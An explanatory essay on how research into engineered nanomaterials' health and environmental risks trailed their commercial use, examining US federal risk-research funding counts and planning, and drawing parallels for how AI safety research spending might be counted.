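# How research on nanomaterial risks fell behind sales, and what that suggests about AI

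## Nanomaterials reach the market before their risks are known

Engineered nanomaterials are materials deliberately made with at least one dimension of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. Examples include the titanium dioxide particles in some sunscreens, the silver particles added to clothing to kill microbes, and carbon nanotubes, which are single-walled or multi-walled hollow carbon fibres of nanometre width.

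Companies were selling products containing nanomaterials by the early 2000s, before scientists could establish which of the materials were harmful or who was exposed to them. A technology's research lag is how far knowledge of its risks trails its sale and use. For nanomaterials the lag has been long. Two decades later, Mortensen, Beach and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Translating nanoEHS data using EPA NaKnowBase and the resource description framework* that US agencies still lacked data on how the materials behave between manufacture and disposal, despite a large and growing literature on their toxicity. Artificial intelligence (AI) may have a similar research lag, since companies are selling it while researchers are still working out how to measure its risks.

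### Size, shape and the body

Familiar substances can have different properties at the nanometre scale. *Nanotechnology* (2008), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, gives the examples of opaque copper becoming transparent and inert metals such as gold becoming catalysts. Manufacturers want these materials because of such changes, which also worry toxicologists.

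Nanoparticles behave differently from coarser grains of the same substance partly because they have more surface for their volume. A sphere's surface-to-volume ratio is 6 divided by its diameter, so a gram of powder has a thousand times as much surface in 10-nanometre grains as in 10-micrometre grains. Chemical reactions tend to happen at surfaces, so a substance that reacts slowly as coarse dust can be quite reactive as nanoparticles. Jeff Morris of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made this point to Schmidt (2009), in *Nanotechnology-Related Environment, Health, and Safety Research*.

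A material's shape also affects its risks. In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, testimony to a House committee, Maynard (2008) criticised the habit of judging a substance by its chemical composition alone. Andrew Maynard was then chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies (PEN), a Washington policy project launched in 2005. He compared a kitchen knife with a skillet. Both are mostly iron, but they have different uses and can injure a cook in different ways, so nobody would write a single safety rule for both because the metal is the same. People can see the difference between a knife and a skillet, but a jar of nanometre-sized titanium dioxide looks like any other white powder, and only an advanced microscope reveals the structure on which its behaviour depends.

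In the 1990s, scientists had begun to abandon the view that a material's composition alone determines its toxicity, when studies of fine inhaled particles found more serious health effects than work on larger particles had led them to expect. The National Research Council's *A Research Strategy for Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials* (2012) traces the concern about nanomaterials partly to those findings. Some of the most telling evidence came from inhalation studies of soot that Schmidt described. Some nanometre-sized soot particles passed through the body's lining cells into the blood and lymph, and from there could reach the bone marrow, spleen, heart and central nervous system.

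Soot is an imperfect guide to the risks of manufactured particles. Its grains vary in size and chemistry, while manufacturers try to make every particle in a batch alike. Maynard suggested to Schmidt that this uniformity could make manufactured particles more harmful. If only some of the particles in soot are harmful, the rest dilute them, but a batch made entirely of a harmful type would have nothing to dilute it. Although this was a conjecture, it shows why decades of air-pollution research could not settle how harmful manufactured particles are.

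### Hazard, exposure and risk

Hazard is the capacity to harm, exposure is contact with the hazard, and risk depends on both. In a 2004 experiment, Eva Oberdörster, a toxicologist at Southern Methodist University, exposed largemouth bass for 48 hours to water containing fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules, and found signs of oxidative stress in their brains. The doses were fairly high and the fish survived. She called the result "a yellow light, not a red one", as Hood reported in *Nanotechnology* (2004). The experiment was evidence of a hazard, but it did not test whether wild fish or people are ever exposed to that much of the substance.

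Exposure varies greatly from product to product. The National Academies' *Review of the Federal Strategy for Nanotechnology* (2009) contrasts skin-care products, which people rub into their bodies, with composites and electronics, which lock the nanomaterial inside a solid. Composites and electronics may expose customers to very little nanomaterial during use, but workers can still come into contact with it in the factory, and so can the public once the product wears out and is thrown away.

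Regulators need hazard data to tell whether contact with a nanomaterial matters, and exposure data to tell which uses to restrict and whether a limit would protect anyone. The two kinds of research also depend on each other. Mark Wiesner, an environmental engineer at Duke University, told Schmidt that toxicity work should not get far ahead of exposure work, but that exposure researchers need toxicity results to know where to look.

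When Schmidt's article was published, no one had linked a case of human toxicity to any of the roughly 2,000 types of nanomaterial in use or development. This offered some reassurance, but not much, because so few people were measuring exposure. Günter Oberdörster, Eva's father and a leading researcher on inhaled particles, thought most nanoparticles might be harmless under real-life conditions, but advised people to avoid exposure until scientists knew more.

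### An American programme and a British warning

By then, the US government had been promoting nanotechnology for years. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in January 2000, and it began in fiscal year 2001 with an annual budget of $464 million, according to *National Nanotechnology Initiative at 20 years* (Roco, 2023). Mihail Roco himself had proposed the initiative at the White House. The NNI coordinates federal agencies' nanotechnology work, and it included 25 agencies by the time GAO reviewed it. Each agency chooses and funds its own research, and GAO noted that the NNI had no funds of its own and no authority to set the agencies' agendas.

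In December 2003, U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) gave the national nanotechnology programme a basis in law. The act lists eleven activities for the programme, including securing American leadership in the field, raising industrial competitiveness and speeding private companies' use of nanotechnology. The tenth is to ensure that researchers consider ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns while the technology develops. The act governs federal research and does not require companies to test nanomaterials before selling them.

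Early public debate about nanotechnology mixed remote fears with practical ones. Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine in 2000 about the dangers of emerging technologies, an activist group called for a moratorium, and Congress asked in the 2003 act for a study of self-replicating machines. On 29 July 2004, Britain's national academies of science and engineering, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*. Their panel expected many benefits from nanotechnologies but singled out one small area, nanoparticles, where uncertainty about health and environmental effects called for immediate research. It recommended regulation to control exposure in the meantime.

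The panel addressed its recommendations to the British government, but people around the world used the report as the starting point for discussing responsible development, according to the National Research Council, which later called it highly influential. The report gave them a specific problem to debate, which was that scientists had too little evidence on manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes to judge the risks.

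Hood, writing two months after the British report, listed sporting goods, tyres, stain-resistant clothing and transparent sunscreens among the products already on sale, and mentioned a Mitsubishi plant in Japan that made fullerenes by the ton. Sean Murdock, who ran the trade association NanoBusiness Alliance, told Hood that the industry could avoid the old mistake of putting a technology on the market too far ahead of health and safety information. He said the risks were real but manageable.

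### How large the market was

By April 2008 PEN had counted just over 600 consumer products that their makers or others described as using nanotechnology. The revenue from such products is much harder to estimate. Many of the dollar figures in circulation came from one New York market analysis firm, Lux Research. GAO attributed its estimate for 2006 to an unnamed industry analyst, and IndustryWeek's *Growth Spurt for Nano by the Numbers* credits Lux with the same sum.

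Lux divided the nanotechnology business into a chain of three stages: raw nanomaterials, intermediate products such as coatings and memory chips, and finished goods such as cars and phones. Its president described the chain to a Senate committee in *Change Required for the National Nanotechnology Initiative as Commercialization Eclipses Discovery* (Nordan, 2008). Much of the disagreement among the estimates below arises because they stop at different stages.

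| Year | Estimated worldwide value | What the figure covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $50 billion | Products incorporating nanotechnology | GAO |
| 2007 | $88 billion | Manufacturing output incorporating "emerging nanotechnology" | Nordan |
| 2007 | $147 billion | Commercial and consumer products containing nanomaterials | Schmidt |
| 2009 | $1 billion, $29 billion and $224 billion | Raw materials, intermediate products and finished goods, in that order | National Research Council |
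| 2014 (forecast) | $2.6 trillion | Products incorporating nanotechnology | GAO |
| 2020 | $1.76 billion | The "overall market size for nanotechnology" | Mortensen and colleagues |
| 2020 | $3 trillion | Devices and systems that depend on nanotechnology to compete | Roco |

Lux published both figures for 2007, about a year apart, and the later one is two-thirds higher. Lux assigned $59 billion of the $147 billion to the United States, according to the American Ceramic Society's *Nanotech market to reach $3.1 trillion by 2015*, so an estimate of about $60 billion for 2007 may cover only the United States rather than the world. The US figure was also uncertain, since the National Science Foundation put US sales that year at up to $70 billion, according to *Engineered Nanoparticles in Consumer Products*.

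In 2009, raw nanomaterials made up $1 billion of the chain's combined $254 billion, or about 0.4 per cent. A car with a thin layer of ceramic nanoparticles in its engine is counted in the third stage as a whole car. For 2014, Lux expected goods containing nanotechnology to reach 15 per cent of the world's manufacturing output, but basic nanomaterials to bring in only about $13 billion of the $2.6 trillion, or about $1 in every $200, as reported in Assembly's *Nanotechnology Poised to Affect Manufacturing Worldwide*.

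The highest estimate for 2020 in the table is about 1,700 times the lowest. Roco's $3 trillion includes about $350 billion of computer chips with features smaller than 100 nanometres, and he conceded that the value of the nanoscale components is difficult to separate from that of the devices containing them. The $1.76 billion figure comes without a definition, but it is too small to plausibly include finished goods. Estimates for nanomaterials alone also differ. *Review on Natural, Incidental, Bioinspired, and Engineered Nanomaterials* gives $7.1 billion for the same year.

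The forecast of $2.6 trillion in sales was probably too high, even on generous accounting. Roco's own series put sales at $1.19 trillion in 2013, so they would have had to more than double in a year to reach the forecast. The same series put sales at only $335 billion in 2010, and some of the rise from 2010 to 2013 may reflect a broader definition of nanotechnology.

These totals are not much use for judging risk. A trillion dollars' worth of chips may release almost nothing that a customer could inhale, while a small trade in loose powder can expose every worker who opens a sack. Tonnage is a better guide, and it was small. The National Research Council estimated that the world produced about 3,500 tons of the main classes of nanomaterial in 2009. But it also found that regulators, and even developers, were still unsure which nanomaterials were on the market and in what quantities.

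### A familiar dilemma, and the comparison with AI

The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, is that people know too little about a new technology's effects to steer it well, but by the time they know enough, firms and customers depend on it and changing course is slow and expensive. The larger the market, the harder it is to change course. A government could have redirected a $1 billion trade in raw materials without much disruption, but an ingredient in 15 per cent of all manufactured goods would have had defenders in every industry. Because estimates of the market's size were so far apart, officials in 2007 could not easily tell how much time they had to act.

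People who compare nanotechnology with AI have this dilemma in mind. The comparison requires three AI terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and it serves some of the same purposes as a toxicity test for a chemical. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, much as a toxicologist might try to explain why a fibre of a certain length and stiffness damages a lung.

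Nanotechnology is worth comparing with AI because the two reached the public in similar ways, although a carbon nanotube and a language model do harm in very different ways. A nanomaterial's composition does not reveal how it will act in the body, and developers cannot determine a frontier model's behaviour from its code or training data. Both therefore have to be tested directly, with methods that are still being worked out while sales go on. Both also spread as ingredients of other products, which leaves responsibility scattered among regulators of food, medicines, workplaces and much else. Nanotechnology is also recent enough to have left a detailed record of budgets, plans, hearings and audits that shows what people knew and when.

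Congress had already connected nanotechnology with AI, for a different reason. In the 2003 act, it told nanotechnology researchers to consider societal concerns, including the possible use of their work in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

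## How much money goes to risk research

In fiscal year 2006, US federal agencies spent about $1.3 billion on nanotechnology research. Some of that paid for research on the environmental, health and safety (EHS) effects of nanomaterials. Estimates of the amount range from $12.8 million to $68 million, or about 1 to 5 per cent of the total. They differ mainly because the people who made them disagreed about which projects counted as risk research.

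| Count for 2006 | Amount | Share of $1.3 billion | Projects included |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNI's 2008 EHS research strategy | $68 million | 5.2% | All 246 projects that the NNI listed as relevant to risk |
| PEN's own inventory, wider count | $37.8 million | 2.9% | Projects of high or substantial relevance |
| NNI's official budget figure | $37.7 million | 2.9% | Projects that agencies reported as primarily about risk |
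| Official figure after an audit | $30.5 million | 2.3% | Projects that auditors agreed were primarily about risk |
| PEN's grading of the NNI's 246 projects, wider count | $28.9 million | 2.2% | Projects of high or substantial relevance |
| PEN's own inventory, strict count | $20.4 million | 1.6% | Highly relevant projects only |
| PEN's grading of the NNI's 246 projects, strict count | $12.8 million | 1.0% | Highly relevant projects only |

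The official figure and the audited one come from GAO's 2008 review of federal EHS research, and the other five come from Maynard's testimony to Congress that April. All seven cover only federal money, so they leave out whatever companies spent testing their own materials.

### The official figure and the audit

The NNI's $37.7 million figure came from the agencies, which each sorted their nanotechnology research into seven categories and reported the totals to the White House budget office. Starting in fiscal 2005, they reported EHS research separately from work on education and on ethical and legal questions. A project counted as EHS research if its primary purpose was to understand or deal with the risks nanotechnology might pose to health and the environment. Budget officials looked at the category totals but not at individual projects.

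GAO reviewed the 119 projects that five agencies had reported as EHS research. These agencies accounted for 96 per cent of the official funding. GAO's staff read abstracts and grant applications to decide each project's main purpose, and discussed doubtful cases with the agencies. They concluded that 22 of the projects, or 18 per cent, were not mainly EHS research. Those 22 had received $6.5 million, which GAO rounded to $7 million in its summary.

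Many of the rejected projects used nanotechnology to solve other environmental or safety problems, such as improving water filters, cleaning polluted soil, and detecting toxic gases in workplaces. A gas sensor may protect workers, but a project to build one does not test whether the nanomaterial inside it is harmful. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, accounted for 20 of the 22 rejected projects. It had reported $21.1 million of EHS research, more than half of the government's total, and GAO accepted $14.7 million of that.

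GAO blamed the way research was categorized. Until 2004, the NNI sorted research into nine "grand challenges", including environmental improvement. The categories introduced in 2005 had no place for such work, so agencies put existing projects in the closest category, EHS. Agencies also had no guidance on dividing the money for a project with several aims. NSF assigned to EHS part of its funding for 16 large research centres, many of which did some work on risk. The other four agencies did not divide any project's money between categories.

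The new categories may also explain part of a jump in the official figures. The NNI's coordination office estimated EHS spending in fiscal 2004 at only $8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the NNI's budget, according to Denison's *A proposal to increase federal funding of nanotechnology risk research* (2005). In Physics Today's *Nanotech risk research needs strategy, money* (2006), Clayton Teague, the office's director, put the 2005 figure at $35 million. Spending on risk research therefore appeared to quadruple in the first year of the new categories. Some of the growth was probably real, but moving a water-filter project to the EHS heading would have raised the total without any new research on risk.

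### PEN's relevance scale

GAO's test allowed only a yes or no, while PEN used projects' published abstracts to grade them on four levels. The examples below show one project at each level, taken from the 246 in the NNI's 2008 strategy, with PEN's estimate of each project's annual funding.

| Grade | What the research is about | Example | Annual funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Specifically and explicitly, nanotechnology's effects on health, safety or the environment | Lung toxicity of carbon nanotubes | $300,000 |
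| Substantial | An application or basic science, but with substantial and explicit relevance to risk | How certain polymers interact with biological membranes | $278,170 |
| Some | An application or basic science that may also produce useful data on risk | An oral diabetes treatment in nanometre-sized capsules | $140,195 |
| Marginal | An application or basic science that adds slightly to knowledge of risk | The National High Magnetic Field Laboratory | $28.6 million |

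A project earned the top grade only if most of its research was explicitly about risk. A study of a new drug did not qualify just because it also tested whether the drug's carrier particles were toxic. Work on a general-purpose instrument did not qualify either, even if toxicologists might later use it.

Maynard told Congress that by this standard only 62 of the 246 projects were highly relevant, and that they had received $12.8 million in 2006. The NNI's $68 million was about five times as much. Maynard thought the NNI was right to list all 246, since each had some bearing on safety, but he objected that it had not graded them or published the funding for each.

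Without those details, the $68 million is hard to interpret. By PEN's estimates, the magnetic laboratory received $28.6 million a year, seven cancer projects that PEN graded as having some relevance received $22.4 million, and the projects of high or substantial relevance received $28.9 million. These sums already exceed the $68 million, at about $80 million, without counting more than a hundred other projects on the list. The NNI may have counted only part of the money for its largest projects, and some projects on the list received nothing in 2006, but readers of the strategy could not check this.

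PEN's count was not exact either. The annex to Maynard's testimony lists 69 projects as highly relevant, not 62, and gives no dollar figure for 16 of them. One of the 69 is titled "single photon sources and detectors", which suggests optics more than toxicology. But because PEN published its list, anyone can check it and recalculate the total.

PEN had also compiled its own inventory of federal projects, in which highly relevant research came to $20.4 million. The NNI had therefore missed about $7.6 million of highly relevant work while listing dozens of projects with little connection to risk. When PEN added the substantially relevant projects in its inventory, the total rose to $37.8 million, almost exactly the NNI's official figure. The match is probably a coincidence, because PEN's total includes medical and basic research that happens to shed light on risk, and the official rule excluded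 such research.

### What the official total left out

The official rule made the NNI's figure too low in some respects and too high in others. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, was paying for work on nanoparticles that carry drugs through the body. Developing these carriers requires finding out how toxic the particles are, whether they build up in tissue, and how they interact with cells. Toxicologists want to know the same things about particles that people inhale or swallow by accident. But NIH reported this research under other headings because its purpose was to develop medicines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology did the same with research on measuring the size, shape and composition of nanomaterials, which is needed to interpret toxicity tests.

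The official total also omitted some research that was entirely about risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no research budget, but between fiscal 2004 and 2007 it used operating funds for 15 projects on the possible health risks of nanomaterials in products it regulates. One tested whether titanium dioxide particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. That project would get the highest grade on PEN's scale, but the NNI did not count it because the FDA was not a research agency.

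GAO's figure of $30.5 million corrects only for overcounting, because GAO did not estimate the value of the research missing from the total. Federal spending on research that could reveal something about risk was certainly higher, and perhaps much higher.

Even so, the strict counts are more useful for judging whether the government was trying to close the research lag. Drug developers test the particles they hope to use in medicines, at doses a doctor would prescribe. They have little reason to test carbon nanotubes in factory air or silver that washes out of socks. Even large sums spent on medical nanotechnology will leave those exposures unstudied if nobody is paid to study them.

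### How much was enough

Maynard had first challenged the official figure in July 2006, in a PEN report titled *Nanotechnology: A Research Strategy for Addressing Risk*. NNI officials had put federal spending on risk research at $100 million a year, and then, using stricter criteria, at $38.5 million. Maynard found $30.6 million of research with any relevance to risk in 2005. Only $10.8 million of that, about 1 per cent of the federal nanotechnology budget, was for research highly relevant to engineered nanomaterials.

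Most of the gap was at NSF. The NNI credited it with $24 million of risk research, of which Maynard judged $2.5 million to be highly relevant. The two agencies with a duty to protect people or the environment through research, the EPA and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), together spent about $4 million on highly relevant work. Maynard counted calendar year 2005 and the NNI gave budgets for fiscal 2006, but he thought the gap was too large for that to explain.

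Teague answered in Physics Today that the government had funded risk research since the NNI began and had steadily increased the amount, which would reach $38 million in 2006. He also called Maynard's report thoughtful and agreed that the government needed a solid strategy. Maynard replied that nobody had published details of the research behind the $38 million, and that the sum was too small in any case.

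Denison, a scientist at the advocacy group Environmental Defense, asked for at least $100 million a year for risk research over several years. He admitted that there was no precise way to calculate the amount, but supported it with benchmarks. Experts at a government workshop in 2004 had called for at least a tenfold increase on the roughly $10 million spent that year. NIOSH, which was spending $2 million to $3 million a year, had estimated that workplace safety alone would need $10 million to $20 million a year for at least a decade. Denison also pointed to asbestos liabilities, which Standard & Poor's thought could reach $200 billion. Spending $100 million a year is small compared with a loss on that scale, though the comparison assumes that early research would have led companies to act.

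In a 2006 report, Maynard asked for $100 million over two years, half Denison's annual rate. The two estimates were not entirely independent, because Maynard had worked at NIOSH and was Denison's source for the agency's estimate of workplace research costs.

In his 2008 testimony, Maynard argued that at least 10 per cent of federal nanotechnology research money should go to EHS research. At least $50 million a year of that should go to specific questions that regulators and companies needed answered quickly, and the rest to more exploratory work. Ten per cent of the 2006 budget would have been $130 million, about ten times the spending he had counted as highly relevant on the NNI's list.

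Maynard also compared American spending with Europe's. Nine European countries and the European Union together spent an estimated $23.6 million on highly relevant research in 2006, including $12.6 million from the EU's central funds. This was nearly twice the $13 million he used for the United States, which covered only projects on the NNI's list. It was about 16 per cent more than the $20.4 million in PEN's own inventory of American research, though the gap would be larger if the European list had similar omissions. Maynard considered both American and European spending far too small, so his case for more money did not depend on the comparison.

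With a percentage floor, safety research grows automatically when the government spends more on the technology. A floor would also have given EHS research some protection in a programme where each agency set its own budget. But a percentage does not show what the necessary research would cost, and it gives agencies a reason to relabel projects. In 2006, the share they spent on EHS research was about 5 per cent by the loosest count and about 1 per cent by the strictest, so a 10 per cent floor would have meant little without a firm rule about what counted. Maynard asked for such a rule. He told Congress that any assessment of risk-research funding was "worthless" unless the public could see the data for each project.

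### Spending after 2006

Official EHS funding rose quickly over the next few years. GAO audited the funding again in 2012 and found that it had reached $90 million in fiscal 2010, or about 5 per cent of the $1.9 billion in federal nanotechnology funding. Adjusted for inflation, it had doubled since 2006. The largest increases were at NIH and the EPA.

This time GAO examined 236 projects at seven agencies. For 43 of them, again 18 per cent, it was not clear that the research was primarily about risk. Those projects received $15.5 million. Without them, EHS funding at the seven agencies was $76.0 million, or 4 per cent of federal nanotechnology research, compared with 2.3 per cent in 2006.

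A small part of that increase came from adding the FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which GAO had not included in the 2006 total. Without them, the 2010 figure is $71.7 million, still more than twice the $30.5 million of 2006. Misclassification inflated both official totals by a similar proportion, so it does not explain the growth between them.

The agencies still used different rules for deciding what counted as environmental, health and safety (EHS) research. NSF officials told GAO that they reported projects with some relevance to EHS, although the official definition required risk to be the main subject. NIOSH reported all of its nanotechnology research as EHS because it saw workplace health as its whole mission. NIH, which had to sort more than 50,000 projects a year, relied on a computer keyword search.

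Drug research was especially hard to classify. US law requires the FDA to weigh a drug's safety and effectiveness together, and the guidance did not say whether research on how well a nanotechnology drug works should count as EHS research. GAO asked for clearer guidance in 2008. The White House science office generally agreed with GAO's findings but had not issued clearer guidance by February 2012.

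GAO also recommended that the science office estimate the cost of the necessary EHS research. An NNI official said in June 2016 that no such estimate existed, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. About a decade after Denison and Maynard gave their figures, the government had none of its own for judging whether 5 per cent was enough.

Federal agencies allocated more than $1.3 billion to EHS research between fiscal 2005 and 2021, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *A look back at the NNI's interagency nanoEHS research collaboration*. They spent about as much on all nanotechnology research in 2006 alone. The average for EHS research, about $76 million a year, is lower than the $90 million allocated in 2010, which suggests the rapid growth of the late 2000s did not continue.

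Later budgets are harder to compare with the earlier series. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) uses five categories, one of which is "responsible development". The NNI uses that phrase for ethical, legal and social research as well as environmental, health and safety (EHS) research, so spending in the new category does not measure EHS research alone.

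The whole budget may also be shrinking. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* lists a record request of $2.2 billion for fiscal 2025. The president's request for 2026 was $1.45 billion, about a third less. Congress can change these amounts, but if it left them unchanged, Maynard's 10 per cent floor would have guaranteed $220 million in 2025 and only $145 million in 2026, although the number of untested materials would not have fallen.

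### Counting AI safety research

The US government's AI budget has no separate category for AI safety research, which is work on how AI models might cause harm and how to prevent it. The president requested $2.8 billion for AI research in fiscal 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The report sorts federal computing research into 12 categories, including AI, cybersecurity, robotics and software quality, but none is for AI safety.

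The AI category covers basic methods, collaboration between people and AI, security and resilience, datasets, and standards and evaluation frameworks. Some of this must be safety research, but the total doesn't show how much. Federal reporting on nanotechnology had the same gap before fiscal 2005, when agencies did not report EHS research separately. The NNI's later experience suggests that if AI safety had its own category, agencies would count some projects as safety research that weren't, but the category would also give auditors a list of projects to check.

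PEN's scale can help sort work within the AI category. Under its definitions, basic research on how machines perceive, learn and plan would usually be of marginal relevance. Work to make AI more robust would have some or substantial relevance, because a robust model makes fewer dangerous mistakes in unfamiliar conditions and is also a better product. Evaluations could receive any of the four grades. One that tests whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon would be highly relevant. A test of how well a model writes software would normally rank much lower, even though a model that programs well may also be good at writing malicious code.

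Spending is hardest to classify when it goes to methods that make a model both safer and more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Raters can mark an answer down for giving dangerous advice, being unhelpful or being badly written. A company could describe the entire cost as safety spending or as product development, and either description would be partly true.

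Under the NNI's primary-purpose rule, the classification would depend on why the company did the work, which outsiders cannot easily check. PEN's scale would allow an intermediate grade, as it did for medical research that also produced toxicity data. A project to improve a chatbot would have some relevance if safer answers were a side benefit, substantial relevance if they were an explicit aim, and high relevance only if most of the research was about preventing harm.

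The share also depends on whether researchers count papers, staff or money. Papers are counted by searching for chosen terms, which can miss relevant work that uses other words. In a 2012 audit, GAO found that NIH's key-word search had overlooked a relevant piece of research worth $35,044. A count of papers also leaves out companies' unpublished work and gives a short essay the same weight as a year of experiments on a frontier model.

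Counts of safety staff rely on job titles, but one engineer may work on both a product and its safeguards. Spending figures depend on how a company divides its computing costs, and the same experiment may measure both a model's usefulness and its dangers. Training the model may cost far more than such experiments, so safety research will seem a much smaller share of spending if the total includes training than if it includes only researchers' pay. A safety team could also be a sizeable share of a company's staff but use very little of its computing power, so reporting only one of these figures would be misleading.

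PEN could challenge the NNI because federal agencies publish descriptions of the projects they fund. To do the same for an AI company, an outsider would need to know what research the company was doing, what each project was for, and how much staff time and computing it used. Companies rarely publish this. Foundations and government agencies are more likely to publish their grants, so a total compiled from public records will tend to capture their spending and miss much of what companies spend.

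The nanotechnology counts left out company spending too. Maynard's 2006 report cites an estimate that the world was spending $9.6 billion a year on nanotechnology research, of which the US government's budget was about a seventh. Still, the government was a large funder of the basic science. In AI, by contrast, private companies develop most frontier models, and many important safety experiments require access to those models and the computers that run them, so even a perfect count of government grants would leave out much of the relevant research. A company that wanted outsiders to trust its own figure could publish a list of its projects with the purpose and cost of each, as Maynard asked the NNI to do.

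## Who plans risk research

Nobody in the US government had both the job of planning research on nanomaterial risks and the power to carry out the plan. The NNI sits within the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body through which the president coordinates science policy. The council's nanotechnology subcommittee has a working group on environmental and health implications, which had 16 member agencies when GAO reviewed it in 2008. The group could call meetings, publish priorities and encourage agencies to share costs, but it could not make an agency study a question or spend enough on it.

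Thirteen of the 25 agencies in the National Nanotechnology Initiative funded nanotechnology research in fiscal 2006, and eight of those funded some environmental, health and safety research. Sally Tinkle of the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences told Schmidt that Congress had set aside no money specifically for nanotoxicology, so agencies had to pay for it from flat budgets with competing priorities.

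### From 75 research needs to 25

In September 2006 the working group published a list of 75 research needs in five categories, without ranking them. In August 2007 it cut the list to 25, five in each category. It ranked the needs within every category except human health, where it considered all five equally important. On 13 February 2008 it released a strategy that compared the 25 needs with the 246 projects from 2006 and suggested when researchers should start on each need.

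GAO made a similar comparison using only the 97 projects that it accepted as mainly about risk.

| Category | Projects in 2006 | Needs with no project |
|---|---|---|
| Human health | 43 | 0 of 5 |
| Environment | 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Risk management | 13 | 1 of 5 |
| Measurement | 11 | 2 of 5 |
| Exposure | 5 | 3 of 5 |

None of the 97 projects set out mainly to identify which groups of people were exposed to nanomaterials, to measure the general public's exposure from factories and products, or to track the health of exposed people. Nineteen projects examined how nanomaterials interact with cells and tissues. In the environment category, three projects addressed the top-ranked need and 11 addressed the fourth-ranked.

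Agencies had chosen these projects before the working group set its priorities, so the mismatch shows how much work they would have had to redirect, not that they ignored the list. The gaps also followed from how the government divided responsibilities. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had the clearest reason to study exposure from consumer goods, but it had no research budget. NIOSH had a research budget, but its mission was to protect workers.

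### The nine elements

The NNI's coordination office had asked for an outside review of the strategy in 2007, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The National Research Council, which advises the government on behalf of the National Academies, appointed a committee led by the toxicologist David Eaton. Its members included Wiesner and Maynard, so the review was not entirely independent of PEN's earlier criticism.

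The National Academies' *Elements of an Effective Nanotechnology Risk-Research Strategy* describes nine elements of a good strategy. The Academies' *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy* then judges the NNI's document against them. The committee gave no separate verdict on review or mechanisms, so the rows for those two elements draw on its general conclusions.

| Element | What a strategy should settle | What the committee found |
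|---|---|---|
| Vision | The ultimate purpose of the research | No clear picture of what scientists should understand in 5 or 10 years |
| Goals | The specific results that safe development requires | A list of needs, but no clear goals |
| State of the science | What scientists already know about possible harm and how to manage it | No evaluation, only a comparison with projects from 2006 |
| Road map | The objectives, their dates and who will do the work | No plan of action, though diagrams gave some timing and sequence |
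| Evaluation | Who will measure progress, and against which milestones | No measures of progress |
| Review | How to revise the strategy as findings arrive | A promise of updates, but no mechanism for reviewing the research |
| Resources | Whether there is enough money and staff, and where to find more | No estimate of either |
| Mechanisms | Which kinds of research and funding to use, and how to coordinate them | Good coordination, but no authority over the agencies |
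| Accountability | Who answers for progress, and how outsiders take part | Lead agencies for each category, but nobody answerable for results |

One of the 25 needs was to "characterize exposures among workers", which researchers could work on indefinitely. The committee's example of a goal, by contrast, was to have an instrument in use by 2010 that measured the number, surface area and mass of the airborne nanoparticles a person encounters. In 2010, anyone could have checked whether such an instrument was in use.

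The committee argued that the NNI could not set priorities sensibly without goals. The committee could not tell why the strategy put off research on alternative ways of measuring surface area for 10 years, despite calling the subject critical, or why it delayed rapid screening methods by five years.

The NNI had also written that filling gaps in research for regulators should not come at the expense of fundamental research. The committee found this surprising, since the NNI had not estimated what filling the gaps would cost.

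The committee thought the agencies' incentives explained much of this. An agency writing its own plan tends to ask what it can do with its existing staff and laboratories, when it should ask what research the country needs. It also has a reason to claim that its current projects meet that need. William Kojola of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, told the committee that the strategy seemed to be a list of projects "cobbled together to look like a strategy". Industry had similar complaints. Terry Medley of the chemical company DuPont asked who had the authority to revise the plan, and an official of the American Chemistry Council wanted a broad view from the top.

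Occupational Health & Safety's *Report Criticizes Government's Research Plan for Nanotech Risk* (2008) notes that the committee did not assess whether nanomaterials already in use posed unreasonable risks. The committee's findings are therefore evidence of poor planning, not of dangerous products.

### The case for coordination

A prepublication copy of the review reached the press in December 2008. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) replied the next month in *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review* (2009), arguing that the committee had judged its document by the wrong standard. The NNI said it had meant the document to describe how agencies would work together, not to serve as a strategic plan. It argued that milestones belonged with the individual agencies, because Congress gave them their money and legal powers. On accountability, it said the director of the White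 House science office was ultimately responsible for all federal research.

Some of the NNI's factual objections were stronger. It had discussed the state of the science in its 2006 document, held a public meeting in January 2007 and invited written comments. It had also published its priorities before it had the data on the 2006 projects, so it could not have based them on that inventory. Schmidt reported that the National Research Council corrected errors in the final version of February 2009 but kept its conclusions.

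The reply on accountability was weaker, because an official responsible for all federal research is unlikely to lose much if nobody measures the public's exposure to carbon nanotubes.

GAO's 2008 review was more favourable to the NNI, and called the agencies' coordination "generally effective". The EPA and NSF had agreed to fund a joint research centre, several agencies had issued shared calls for grant proposals, and a toxicologist from the Consumer Product Safety Commission had gone to work in an EPA research office. Officials also said the meetings let regulators influence projects early, when researchers could still adapt them to produce the data regulators needed.

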